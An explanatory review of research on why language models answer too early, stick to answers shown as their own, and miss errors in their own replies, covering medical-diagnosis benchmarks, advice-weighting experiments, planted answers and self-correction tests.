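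Models do better when each turn brings a separate task. *ToolTurns* (2026) gives models a series of related requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the first and 68.6% on the second follow-up. This gap may overstate the real drop, because the judge did not see evidence the model had gathered for earlier requests. Laban and colleagues likewise found no clear loss when they split a translation task, since a model can translate two new sentences without changing the earlier ones. Models have more trouble when a late fact changes the whole answer, as in the melting snowballs example.

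All the split conversations use a simulated user. The instructions in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), for instance, call this user "inherently lazy" and forbid it to reveal more than one shard at a time. Real people may give several facts at once, but they also change their minds, and Laban suspects that losses with real users are larger.

### A medical case, one finding at a time

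Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, applied the same idea to diagnosis. Their benchmark, MINT, contains 1,035 multiple-choice cases from five existing collections, the largest being 600 cases from MedQA. A model split each case into pieces such as the patient's age, main complaint, examination findings and laboratory results. As a check, the researchers rejoined the pieces and found that accuracy hardly changed.

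The study tested 11 models: three commercial ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini), four general models with downloadable weights, and four models trained for medicine. Each model worked in two conditions. In the question-first condition, it saw the question and the answer options before any facts about the patient. At every turn it could wait, answer or change its answer, and it was instructed to wait if it had too little information. In the question-last condition, it received the same facts in the same order but saw the question only at the end.

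Many models answered before they had all the evidence. Fang and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini gave over 55% of its answers within the first two turns. In cases with nine turns, on average, GPT-5-mini answered at turn 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at turn 6.5, while Med42-v2-70B, a medical model, always answered at the first turn. Across the benchmark, Med42-v2-70B answered 99.9% of the cases before seeing any facts about the patient.

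GPT-5-mini was wrong in 18.5% of the answers it gave in the first two turns. Its correct answers may still have been premature, since a list of options makes it easier to be right with little evidence. Every case also has a correct answer among the options, unlike the unanswerable medical questions that other researchers use.

### Early answers and lasting closure

The MedQA results show what happened after the early answers:

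| Model | First answer | Final answer, question first | Answer, question last | Everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 31.8% | 32.4% | 57.0% | 67.9% |

GPT-5-mini often answered too soon, but it recovered and finished within a point of its score when shown everything at once. Med42-v2-70B finished 18 points below its own all-at-once score. Receiving the facts in pieces accounts for 7.3 of those points, which the model lost even when the question came last. The other 10.7 points are the lasting loss from having the question first.

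Even those 10.7 points do not show that Med42-v2-70B clung to its first answers. It changed its answer at some point in 58% of cases, and some of those changes left it wrong. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, is a clearer case of lasting closure. It changed its answer in only 8% of cases and corrected just 3% of its wrong first answers, although it could reach 57% when the question came last. (It gave no final answer in about 12% of the question-first cases, and its percentages leave these out.)

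Answering early and keeping that answer are therefore separate problems, and a test that records only the first answer cannot distinguish them. According to the abstract of Fang and colleagues' paper, delaying the question improved first-answer accuracy by up to 62.6%. That figure is in percentage points and comes from Med42-v2-70B on a set of skin cases. The model's first answers were right 29.3% of the time when the question came first and 91.9% when it came last. But with the question first, the model was guessing before it had any facts, while with the question last it had the whole case. Its final answers with the question first were right 89.9% of the time, so delaying the question improved final accuracy by 2 points.

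Whether delaying the question matters therefore depends partly on when somebody acts on the answer. If a doctor reads GPT-5-mini's answer only after the model has received the whole case, asking the question late gains almost nothing. But the man with chest pain may take an antacid and go to bed after the first reply. Fang and colleagues present the delayed question as a tool for analysis rather than a realistic way to run a medical assistant, since patients usually begin with their question. A clinic's software could still collect the history and test results before asking a model for a diagnosis.

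### How often the revisions helped

Fang and colleagues also report that helpful revisions occurred at up to 10.6 times the rate of harmful ones. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. Both are percentages of all the cases it answered, as the arithmetic confirms: 76.5 + 20.0 − 1.7 = 94.8.

The rates look different as shares of the wrong and the right first answers:

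| Model | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers spoiled | Ratio of these two rates | Ratio in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 20.0 of 23.5 (85%) | 1.7 of 76.5 (2%) | about 38 | 11.8 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 34.2 of 61.5 (56%) | 4.3 of 38.5 (11%) | about 5 | 8.0 |

The paper's ratio makes GPT-5-mini look worse than it was, because it had few wrong answers to correct. It flatters Med42-v2-70B, which had many.

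The figure of 10.6 matches the average of seven ratios for the commercial models, and isn't a maximum either. The average leaves out eight other ratios that are undefined because there were no harmful flips. Some of the ratios rest on very few harmful flips. GPT-5-mini's ratio of 23 on one collection of 174 cases appears to depend on just one.

The larger problem with the ratio is that new facts arrived at every turn, so a model that changed its answer from reflux to a heart attack may have done so because it had seen the troponin result. Fang and colleagues call this self-correction, but any sound reasoner would do the same with more evidence. It does not show that a model would improve if asked to think again about the same facts. Not every model used the new facts well, either. Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model, changed right answers to wrong ones in 16.0% of MedQA cases and corrected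 wrong ones in only 9.6%.

### Why laboratory results prompt an answer

Fang and colleagues then moved the laboratory results to different points in ten-turn cases to see when GPT-5-mini would first answer. When the results came at turn 2, it first answered at that turn in 75.0% of cases. When they came at turn 5 or turn 10, it first answered on seeing them in only 13.9% and 8.3% of cases, respectively. The effect was strongest for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests, such as hormonal disorders and infections. When the results came at turn 2, 88.0% of first answers for these diseases came at that turn, compared with 45.5% for other diseases.

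These comparisons exaggerate the effect somewhat, because GPT-5-mini had already answered many cases by turn 5 and could not give a first answer to them later. The sample may also be much smaller than the 249 cases the paper reports, since the percentages fit counts from 25 cases of the first kind and 11 of the second.

The experiment did not test why laboratory results have this effect. One likely reason is that they often separate diagnoses more sharply than symptoms do. For example, a raised troponin rules out more than a burning pain does. The effect is also stronger in diseases that depend on such tests, which fits this explanation. If so, answering once the results arrive is partly reasonable. Another possibility is that written exam cases tend to give test results near the end, so models may have learned that an answer usually follows them.

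The timing of the laboratory results had little effect on overall accuracy. GPT-5-mini's first answers were right in 76.8% of cases with early results, 77.6% with middle ones and 77.1% with late ones. The abstract says that holding back such information prevents a drop of up to 23.3%, but this figure matches a gap caused by the timing of the question. When the results came late, Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answers were right in 69.1% of cases with the question first and 92.4% with the question last.

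### Training a model when to close a case

Telling models to wait had limited success in MINT, and a warning barely helped GPT-4o. Training has worked better: *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes how models can teach themselves to handle split instructions. The method closed 75–100% of the performance gap between receiving all the shards at once and receiving them one by one, though the smallest model became somewhat worse at handling single messages.

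In those tasks the missing facts always arrive eventually. An investigator may never get them, and then the right decision is to leave the case open. Bi and colleagues, who found that Gemini 3.8 Flash closed cases official investigators had left undetermined, trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to decide whether to close a case. They assembled 731 cases from transport and chemical accidents, vehicle defects and computer server failures. The model starts with a short opening record and a list of neutral titles for the remaining evidence. At each turn it notes its current hypotheses and can request up to 12 more items. Within 15 turns it must either close the case and state a cause, or leave it open and explain what is missing.

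The training had two stages. In the first, GPT-6 Sol wrote example investigations, and the small model learned to imitate 545 of them. GPT-6 Sol could see the official findings as it wrote, except in the server cases, which had no official report and which it judged for itself. In the second stage, the small model investigated cases itself. It received a reward of +1 when its decision on whether to close a case was right and −1 when it was wrong, with small deductions for faults such as citing evidence it had not read. This stage did not reward it for naming the right cause.

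The researchers tested the models on 64 cases, of which 23 should close and 41 should stay open:

| Investigator | Closed when it should | Left open when it should | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 81.2% | 18.7% | 49.9% |
| After imitation | 44.9% | 93.5% | 69.2% |
| After imitation and rewards | 81.2% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 58.5% | 79.3% |
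| Rule that looks only at the source | 78.3% | 87.8% | 83.0% |

Imitation alone made the model too cautious, and it left open more than half of the cases it should have closed. The rewards corrected this. But the average score proves little by itself, because a rule that goes only by the type of source, without reading the evidence, scores 83.0% (last row). Most aviation and vehicle-defect cases in the collection stay open, and most accident-board cases close. Within each type of source, where such a rule can score only 50%, the fully trained model reached 74.1%. The researchers had also used 22 of the 64 cases to choose which version of that model to keep.

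Rewarding only the decision made the model better at deciding which cases to close, but also made it rely less on the evidence that should decide this. Removing the evidence behind a conclusion had a 26-point effect on whether the model closed a case before the rewards, and a 16-point effect after them. In cases where the removed facts did not seem to appear anywhere else in the file, the effect fell from 23 points to 5. An attempt to reward the quality of the written conclusions on every run, as judged by another model, went worse, and the small model soon closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed.

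Imitation training reduced the share of answers in which the model presented suggestions as established facts from 97% to 35%, but barely changed how often it named the right cause (54% before, 56% after). When the trained model left a case open, it named the specific missing evidence only 32% of the time, so a human investigator would often not know what to look for next.

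## Why a model sticks to an answer it can see it gave

When Li and colleagues blanked out a model's earlier replies, they removed its answers along with the wrong assumptions and half-finished programs in those replies. To test whether a model keeps an answer merely because the answer appears earlier in the conversation, researchers need replies that contain only an answer.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used questions that a model can answer with one letter. Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which answered 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities. For Ban Pa Sak, for example, the options were (a) 16.8 and (b) 25.3. The wrong option was always 50% above or below the true figure, which made the task hard enough that Gemma got about three-quarters of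 the questions right. The researchers measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave the two letters, rescaled to match how often it was right.

Gemma then received a second prompt with the same question, its first answer and some advice. In half of the trials, it could see the letter it had chosen. In the other half, the researchers replaced the letter with "xx" and told the model so. The advice supposedly came from another language model trained on the same data, and the prompt listed this adviser's accuracy as 50% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The adviser's answer was the same as Gemma's, the other option, or also replaced with "xx". Gemma could then keep its first answer or change it. The researchers tested every question under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

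Gemma switched to the other option in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted that answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Gemma still switched more often when the contrary advice came from an adviser with a higher stated accuracy, whether its first answer was hidden or visible.

The trials without advice isolate the effect of seeing the answer. Gemma never changed a visible answer in these trials. When the answer was hidden, the published averages imply that it switched about 12% of the time. These switches occurred because the researchers sampled its words with some randomness. Kumaran and colleagues call the difference choice-supportive bias, meaning greater confidence in an option merely because one has already chosen it.

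### How far should advice move the model?

To judge how far the advice should have moved Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule.

Suppose a model is 80% confident in (b), and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses (a). If (b) is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If (a) is correct, the adviser is right, which happens 70% of the time. So

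P(b is correct | adviser says a) = (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

Confidence in (b) should fall by 17 points, to about 63%, and the model should keep its answer. With two options, the model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its answer. An adviser who is right half the time should have no effect.

Gemma departed from this standard in two opposite ways. Seeing its answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a 0-to-1 scale, after the researchers allowed for the advice. But when its answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. In the worked example, a fall 2.58 times too large would take confidence from 80% to about 37%, and the model would switch. The ratio is an average, so individual cases differ. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its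 confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

The overreaction is clearest with the worst adviser, whose accuracy the prompt gave as 50% and described as random chance. When Gemma could not see its own answer, it still switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. With an adviser who was right 70% of the time, that threshold rose to about 96%, although under Bayes' rule it should be 70%.

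The next table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, on average:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | +0.210 |
| Agrees with the first answer | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Disagrees with the first answer | −0.300 | +0.086 |

When Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, the two errors largely cancelled out, and its confidence ended up only a little too high. Hiding the answer therefore helps when there is no new evidence, because it removes the excess confidence, but hurts when the advice is contrary, because nothing then offsets the overreaction.

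### The same test on other models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models, using harder questions for GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. All of them switched less often when they could see their first answer:

| Model | Reduction in switching when the answer was visible, all advice | Switched on contrary advice, answer hidden | Switched on contrary advice, answer visible |
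|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% |

Whether a model sticks to its first answer can depend on whether anyone disagrees with it. Without advice, GPT-4o switched in 35.2% of trials when its first answer was hidden but in only 0.7% when it was visible. When an adviser disagreed, it switched almost as often with the answer visible as with it hidden. A test without any disagreement would therefore make GPT-4o seem stubborn, while a test with contrary advice would make it seem easily swayed.

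A small DeepSeek model scored near chance on the latitude questions, so the researchers instead asked it which of two numbers was divisible by 8. It got 74.2% of these right, about as many as the other models got right on latitudes, but it could not use the advice sensibly. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), so the researchers did not analyze its results further.

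The bias extends beyond questions about latitudes and questions with two options. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B factual questions with four options and fitted a statistical model to its behaviour, using its initial confidence, the advice, and whether its first answer was visible. The statistical model also closely predicted Gemma's confidence and switching on school maths problems, which it had not been fitted to.

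### Copying, ready-made answers or ownership

Gemma must have read the question again rather than only copying the letter it saw, based on a test by Kumaran and colleagues. They asked which of two numbers was even, a task the model always gets right, and in some trials replaced its visible correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time. However, it still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of trials on this trivial task, and copying may play a larger part when the model doesn't know the right answer.

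Another possible explanation is that a model relies more on the transcript than on what it learned in training. The transcript contains its first answer but not the latitude of Ban Pa Sak. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the transcript contained everything the model needed. The model still switched less often when its first answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%). The paper's text reports no significant difference in the size of the bias from the original experiment, while a caption describes it as significantly smaller. Most of the effect remained in either case. A weaker version of the explanation may still hold, because reusing a single letter is easier than finding the right city in a list of 400.

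To test whether Gemma anchors on any answer it can see, whoever gave it, the researchers told it that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared. Gemma switched in 31.3% of trials when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, which is not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for consistency with the model's own answers.

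The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the prompt about Gemma's own answer did not. Gemma may have ignored the other model's answer partly because the warning made it sound unreliable. A fairer comparison would state the same accuracy for both answers and change only the author.

Other researchers have found that authorship affects how a model judges an answer, though they disagree about how much. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six models with downloadable weights were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models with tasks adapted from psychology and found that models may judge options in ways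 that support their initial choices.

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found a much smaller effect when they asked models to rate the reliability of a proposed answer from 1 to 7, changing only the line that named its author. Across 40 model versions, the average rating was 0.105 points higher when the line named the model itself than when it named another assistant. Comparisons with unsigned answers suggest that about half of this gap (0.058 points) comes from models giving higher ratings to answers labeled as their own, and the rest (0.047 points) from giving lower ratings to answers labeled as another assistant's, although neither figure is precise. The label did not affect whether models corrected wrong answers, because they corrected all of them.

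These results may differ so much because the tasks differ. A model that rates an answer has to assess it as text, whereas Gemma had to choose an option again and could repeat its earlier choice. A preference of a tenth of a point on a rating scale would seldom change a decision unless two options were nearly tied.

A model can usually tell who wrote an answer only from the label, and the label seems to determine whether the model favours that answer. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers convinced one model that it was another, and it then favoured the identity they had given it. This favouritism affected how models evaluated job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. If the label is enough, an experimenter should be able to make a model defend an answer it never gave by falsely labelling that answer as the model's own.

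### Planting an answer the model never gave

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tried this with 78 moral dilemmas and eight models. In one dilemma, a hospital with too few beds in a pandemic must choose between a single young adult and a middle-aged parent of three. The model gives a number from 1 (strongly prefer the young adult) to 7 (strongly prefer the parent). Moral dilemmas suit this test because they have no agreed answer that would show the model that the planted answer is wrong.

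One experiment reminded models of an answer they had actually given, then presented an argument for a different position. Most models moved a good part of the way towards that position when it was close to their own, and much less of the way when it was distant. Some control trials gave the reminder without an argument, but none gave the argument without the reminder, so the experiment cannot show whether the reminder made models harder to persuade.

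The planting experiment isolates the effect of the reminder better. If a model preferred 5, for example, Wang and Koch presented the same dilemma in a new request with the line "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3". They told the model to begin with a number and justify its choice in a sentence or two. They counted the planted answer as adopted if the model now gave 3 a higher probability than 5. Other versions attributed the 3 to the user or to another AI assistant, or just told the model to consider position 3 and evaluate it carefully.

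The table shows how often each model adopted the planted answer:

| Model | "Your" previous answer | The user's | Another AI's | Told to consider it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.2% | 89.5% |
| Phi-4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 84.8% |
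| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 53.8% |

All eight models adopted the answer more often when it was supposedly their own than when it came from another AI. The gap was 74 points in GPT-4o and only 5 in GPT-5.4, but it was still 27 in Qwen-3.7-Max, which is also recent. The models wrote the number before the justification, so writing the justification did not cause them to adopt the planted answer.

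GPT-5.4 adopted only 13.2% of the answers that were supposedly its own, but 84.8% of those it was told to consider, so it was not simply firmer in its views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models showed the same pattern. If a user asks one of these models to consider an alternative, the model may therefore adopt it when the user only wanted it to weigh the alternative.

Wang and Koch then varied the wording of the reminder on 20 of the dilemmas to find out which words mattered. GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 80.6% of the time with the full line. This fell to 24.2% without "Note that", 13.3% without "your", and 10.8% when the line mentioned only "an earlier response". GPT-4o therefore needed both "Note that" and "your". For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough by itself (35.8%, against 10.0% for the neutral wording). GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini responded little to any of these changes.

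In a further request, the researchers repeated the planted answer and added an argument for the model's original preference. In trials where the model had adopted the planted answer, GPT-4o still favoured it 26% of the time, GPT-5.4 27%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 47% and Qwen-2.5 86%. Whether the answer had first been presented as the model's own made little difference.

Wang and Koch interpret this persistence as commitment, comparing it to the way people defend positions they have taken. But the later request was independent of the earlier one. It repeated the line about the planted answer but omitted the model's written justification, so the model could not see that it had defended the answer. A simpler explanation is that the same line swayed the model again, despite the argument. To test for commitment, the researchers would need to keep the model's justification in the transcript in some trials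 and remove it in others.

According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), psychologists ran a related experiment in which GPT-4o itself wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its stated opinion of him then shifted to match. This resembles how people change their attitudes to fit what they have done. However, the arguments in the essay could influence a model's next answer no matter who wrote them.

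### How far these results reach

The models in the visible-and-hidden experiment are now old, and the researchers could give o1-preview only 150 questions per condition because of the cost. Wang and Koch's results suggest that newer models respond less to a claimed earlier answer, but their experiment planted false answers and never hid real ones. A model may reject a planted answer and still stick to its own. For instance, GPT-5.4 could reject a planted 3 because it would have chosen 5, a mismatch that would never arise with its real answer.

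The questions were also very short, and the answers were single letters, so the results don't show how a model's stated reasons affect the bias. A chat assistant that diagnoses reflux usually gives its reasons, which stay in the transcript along with the diagnosis. They might strengthen the bias by giving the model more to agree with. They might also weaken it, because a model that has written "no sign of heart trouble" has something specific to check when the troponin result arrives.

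In the hidden condition, the prompt told the model that its original answer had been replaced by "xx", which might have suggested that something was wrong with the answer. If so, some of the switching came from the message rather than the missing letter. Asking the question without mentioning an earlier answer would avoid this.

Finally, the adviser was fictional, and the experiment's design determined when it disagreed with Gemma, even when the prompt described it as always right. Since Gemma's first answers were right about three-quarters of the time, about three-quarters of the contrary advice was wrong, and following it would often have changed a right answer to a wrong one. The experiment can therefore show whether a model gives the right weight to the accuracy it is told about, but not whether resisting advice makes its answers better or worse in ordinary use.

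### When consistency is reasonable

Relying on an earlier answer can be useful. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model uses its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it. People seem to do something similar. In an experiment they cite, people judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction, and their estimates leaned towards their first judgment. Committing to one answer saves the effort of keeping every possibility in mind and keeps later actions consistent with earlier ones.

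An earlier answer is more useful as a stand-in for the work behind it when the model has lost more of that work. If a model reasoned for several pages and the system then discarded the reasoning, the answer may be all that remains of it. This could justify some of the bias in o1-preview, which reasons before it answers but received only an answer letter in the second prompt. It doesn't justify the bias in Gemma, which answered at once and could repeat all the work behind its answer by rereading the question.

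An earlier answer could also serve as a second opinion. When two independent advisers, each right 75% of the time on two-option questions, give the same answer, they are right 90% of the time. But a model's second attempt is not independent of its first. Gemma's first answers were wrong about 24% of the time, and when they were hidden and it received no advice, it switched only about 12% of the time, so it must have repeated at least half of its mistakes. Another model with equal accuracy and different weaknesses would provide better confirmation, yet the models in these experiments gave more weight to answers labelled as their own.

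The calibration figures show that Gemma's confidence was about right when it could not see its first answer. That answer was equally likely to be right whether or not the researchers displayed it later, so the 0.21 rise in confidence when they did must have made Gemma overconfident. It is uncertain whether this rise reflects anything like belief. The researchers measured how likely Gemma was to write a particular letter, and having that letter in the transcript may make Gemma more likely to write it again for reasons unrelated to the question.

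Consistency also has a practical benefit, since a patient would be right to distrust an assistant that changed its diagnosis without new information. When GPT-4o could not see its earlier answer and received no advice or other new information, it changed its answer in more than a third of trials. Seeing the earlier answer almost eliminated these changes.

Ideally, a model would keep this stability without the excess confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* proposes presenting the model's unchanged answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is. This improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining. The method corrects the confidence figure but not the underlying bias, so a doctor would learn that the reflux diagnosis is less certain than it sounds, but the assistant would not be prompted to reconsider it.

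## Why models miss errors in their own text

In the experiments with visible and hidden answers, the model received a second prompt to choose again. In ordinary use, it often gets no such prompt and has to notice mistakes in its own text unaided. If it misses one, it may not know the right answer, or it may know enough to find the mistake but not check. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations by putting the same error in two different places.

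One of the easiest questions is 1 + 1. In one version, the model continues a reply of its own that already begins "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the user at length and suggested counting blocks, but when the error was in its own reply, it ended its turn without correcting it.

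The test has three parts: 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school maths problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the worked solution, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that models had actually made. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply's final answer was correct.

### Calculating the blind spot

Tsui compares how often a model reaches the right answer in the two versions:

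blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message).

Suppose a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75, or 75%. A weaker model with recovery rates of 40% and 10% has the same blind spot, although the gap between its rates is 30 percentage points rather than 60. The blind spot is negative if a model recovers from more errors in its own reply than in the user's message.

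Tsui tested 14 models with downloadable weights that answer without a separate reasoning stage. On average, their success rate at correcting an error was 64.5% lower when the error was in their own reply than when the same error was in the user's message. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was smaller in two commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Four models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on tasks outside maths, such as keeping track of objects that change hands.

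Models differed widely. Llama 4 Scout recovered from a trivial error in its own reply 97.6% of the time, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning switched off, did so 0.4% of the time.

Moving the error between a user's message and the model's own reply also changes what the model has to do next. The model must respond to a user's message, and a wrong answer there seems to invite a correction. When "The answer is 3" appears in its own reply, the model can reasonably stop because the reply is complete. Tsui accepts that the design cannot separate the effect of who supposedly wrote the error from the effect of its position in the conversation.

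### Errors the models really made

In most of these tests, somebody else wrote the error and put it in the model's reply. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the collection.

Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model knew enough to catch. The remaining 90% or so are ambiguous, since a model that misses an error in both places may not know the right answer. Even the corrected errors don't prove that authorship mattered, because the model had a second attempt at each problem, and some second attempts succeed no matter who the first is attributed to.

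Doctors also disagree about whether wrong diagnoses come from faulty thinking or missing knowledge. The inserted errors show that a model can have the knowledge and not use it. The natural errors suggest that unused knowledge accounts for a minority of mistakes, at least in these small models, though the true share could be higher than Tsui's lower bound.

An obvious remedy is to show a model its own work as if it came from elsewhere. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing work in a new session for this reason, but does not measure whether this removes the blind spot. Labeling the work as someone else's would, by itself, fix at most about one in nine natural errors, based on Tsui's figures.

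### Corrections in the training data

Tsui suggests that models miss their own errors because their training examples rarely show people correcting themselves. Developers fine-tune a chat model by training it further on example replies, which are mostly polished answers. A person who makes a mistake while writing one of these replies usually deletes it, so the model isn't trained on the mistake followed by its correction.

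To check this, Tsui counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hold on" in eight training sets. In the five ordinary ones, the median example contained none, and at least 95% of examples contained at most one. Two large collections of reasoning written by models had medians of 30 and 170. The gap is very large, but these are counts per example, so part of it reflects the length of the reasoning, and "however" does not always introduce a correction.

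Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The accuracy figures show where the improvement came from:

| Test | Error in own reply, before | After | Error in user's message, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% |
| School maths | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Harder maths | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% |

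The model became much better at correcting errors in its own replies on all three tests. But on the first two, it also became worse at correcting users' errors, which makes the blind spot look smaller than it otherwise would. On the trivial questions, the blind spot fell to 9%, but it would have been 22% if accuracy on users' errors had not changed.

More than 98% of the training examples were not about maths, so the model probably learned a general habit of checking rather than better arithmetic. Tsui attributes a large share of the improvement to the corrections in the examples. However, the rest of the text is an imperfect baseline because it also rejects wrong options in multiple-choice questions.

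Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, provide independent evidence that models get the words they use to correct themselves from training data. They tracked the use of "wait" in open models during training. Of 14 models that started from a base model lacking the word and were trained on written reasoning, 13 came to use it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers without showing it how to reach them, produced the word in only 1 of 18 runs from such a base model.

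In those 18 runs, however, accuracy on a set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, so a model can become much better at maths without learning to write "wait". Kou and colleagues measured only the use of the word, so some of these models may check their work in other words or make fewer mistakes to begin with.

Missing training examples can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning stage, using the same weights. When the error was in its own reply, Qwen3-32B averaged 89.4% on Tsui's three tests with reasoning on and 4.5% with it off. The model had learned to correct itself, but rarely did so with reasoning off.

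### Adding the word "Wait"

If the ability is there but unused, a small prompt might bring it out. Tsui added "Wait" directly after the error in the model's reply and let the model continue. Without any training, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Other words that signal a change of direction also helped:

| What the model continues from | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
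| Error in its own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Every item in the test contains an error, so the test doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are right, and "Wait" raises recovery on the other 5% from 18.3% to 79.6%, as it did on school maths. The model would then correct about 3 more answers in every 100. If "Wait" also made the model abandon more than about 3.2% of its right answers, overall accuracy would fall. That limit would be lower for natural errors, which are harder to correct.

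Models that write "wait" on their own also write it after correct steps. Kou and colleagues gave a version of OLMo-3, an openly documented model, partial solutions with and without an arithmetic error. The model wrote "wait" soon after 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without. At those rates, if one step in ten were wrong, only about a quarter of the "waits" would follow an error. According to *Oops, Wait* (2026), the word sometimes introduces a new line of thought before the model has settled on an answer, and sometimes only a check afterwards.

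The word "wait" has to go inside the model's unfinished reply, which most commercial systems do not allow. If a user types it in the next message instead, the model receives an objection from somebody else.

### Directions inside a model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. We can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers, as "north-east" on a map means going north and east together. Researchers find a direction by running a model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect and subtracting the average activations of one set from those of the other.

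They can then change the activations while the model runs. In steering, they add or subtract a multiple of the direction. To remove a direction, they set every activation's position along it to the same average value and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands and is (5, 2). If the direction is the first coordinate and the average value along it is 1, removing the direction gives (1, 2).

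A model may not use an error signal that researchers can detect in its activations. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple formula to recognise faulty reasoning from a model's activations. Given one correct and one faulty piece of reasoning, it could tell which was which about 95% of the time. Yet the models gave their faulty reasoning an average confidence of 4.55 out of 5, nearly as high as the 4.87 they gave to correct reasoning. The researchers also could not use the signal to repair the errors, which suggests that it indicates faulty reasoning without controlling it.

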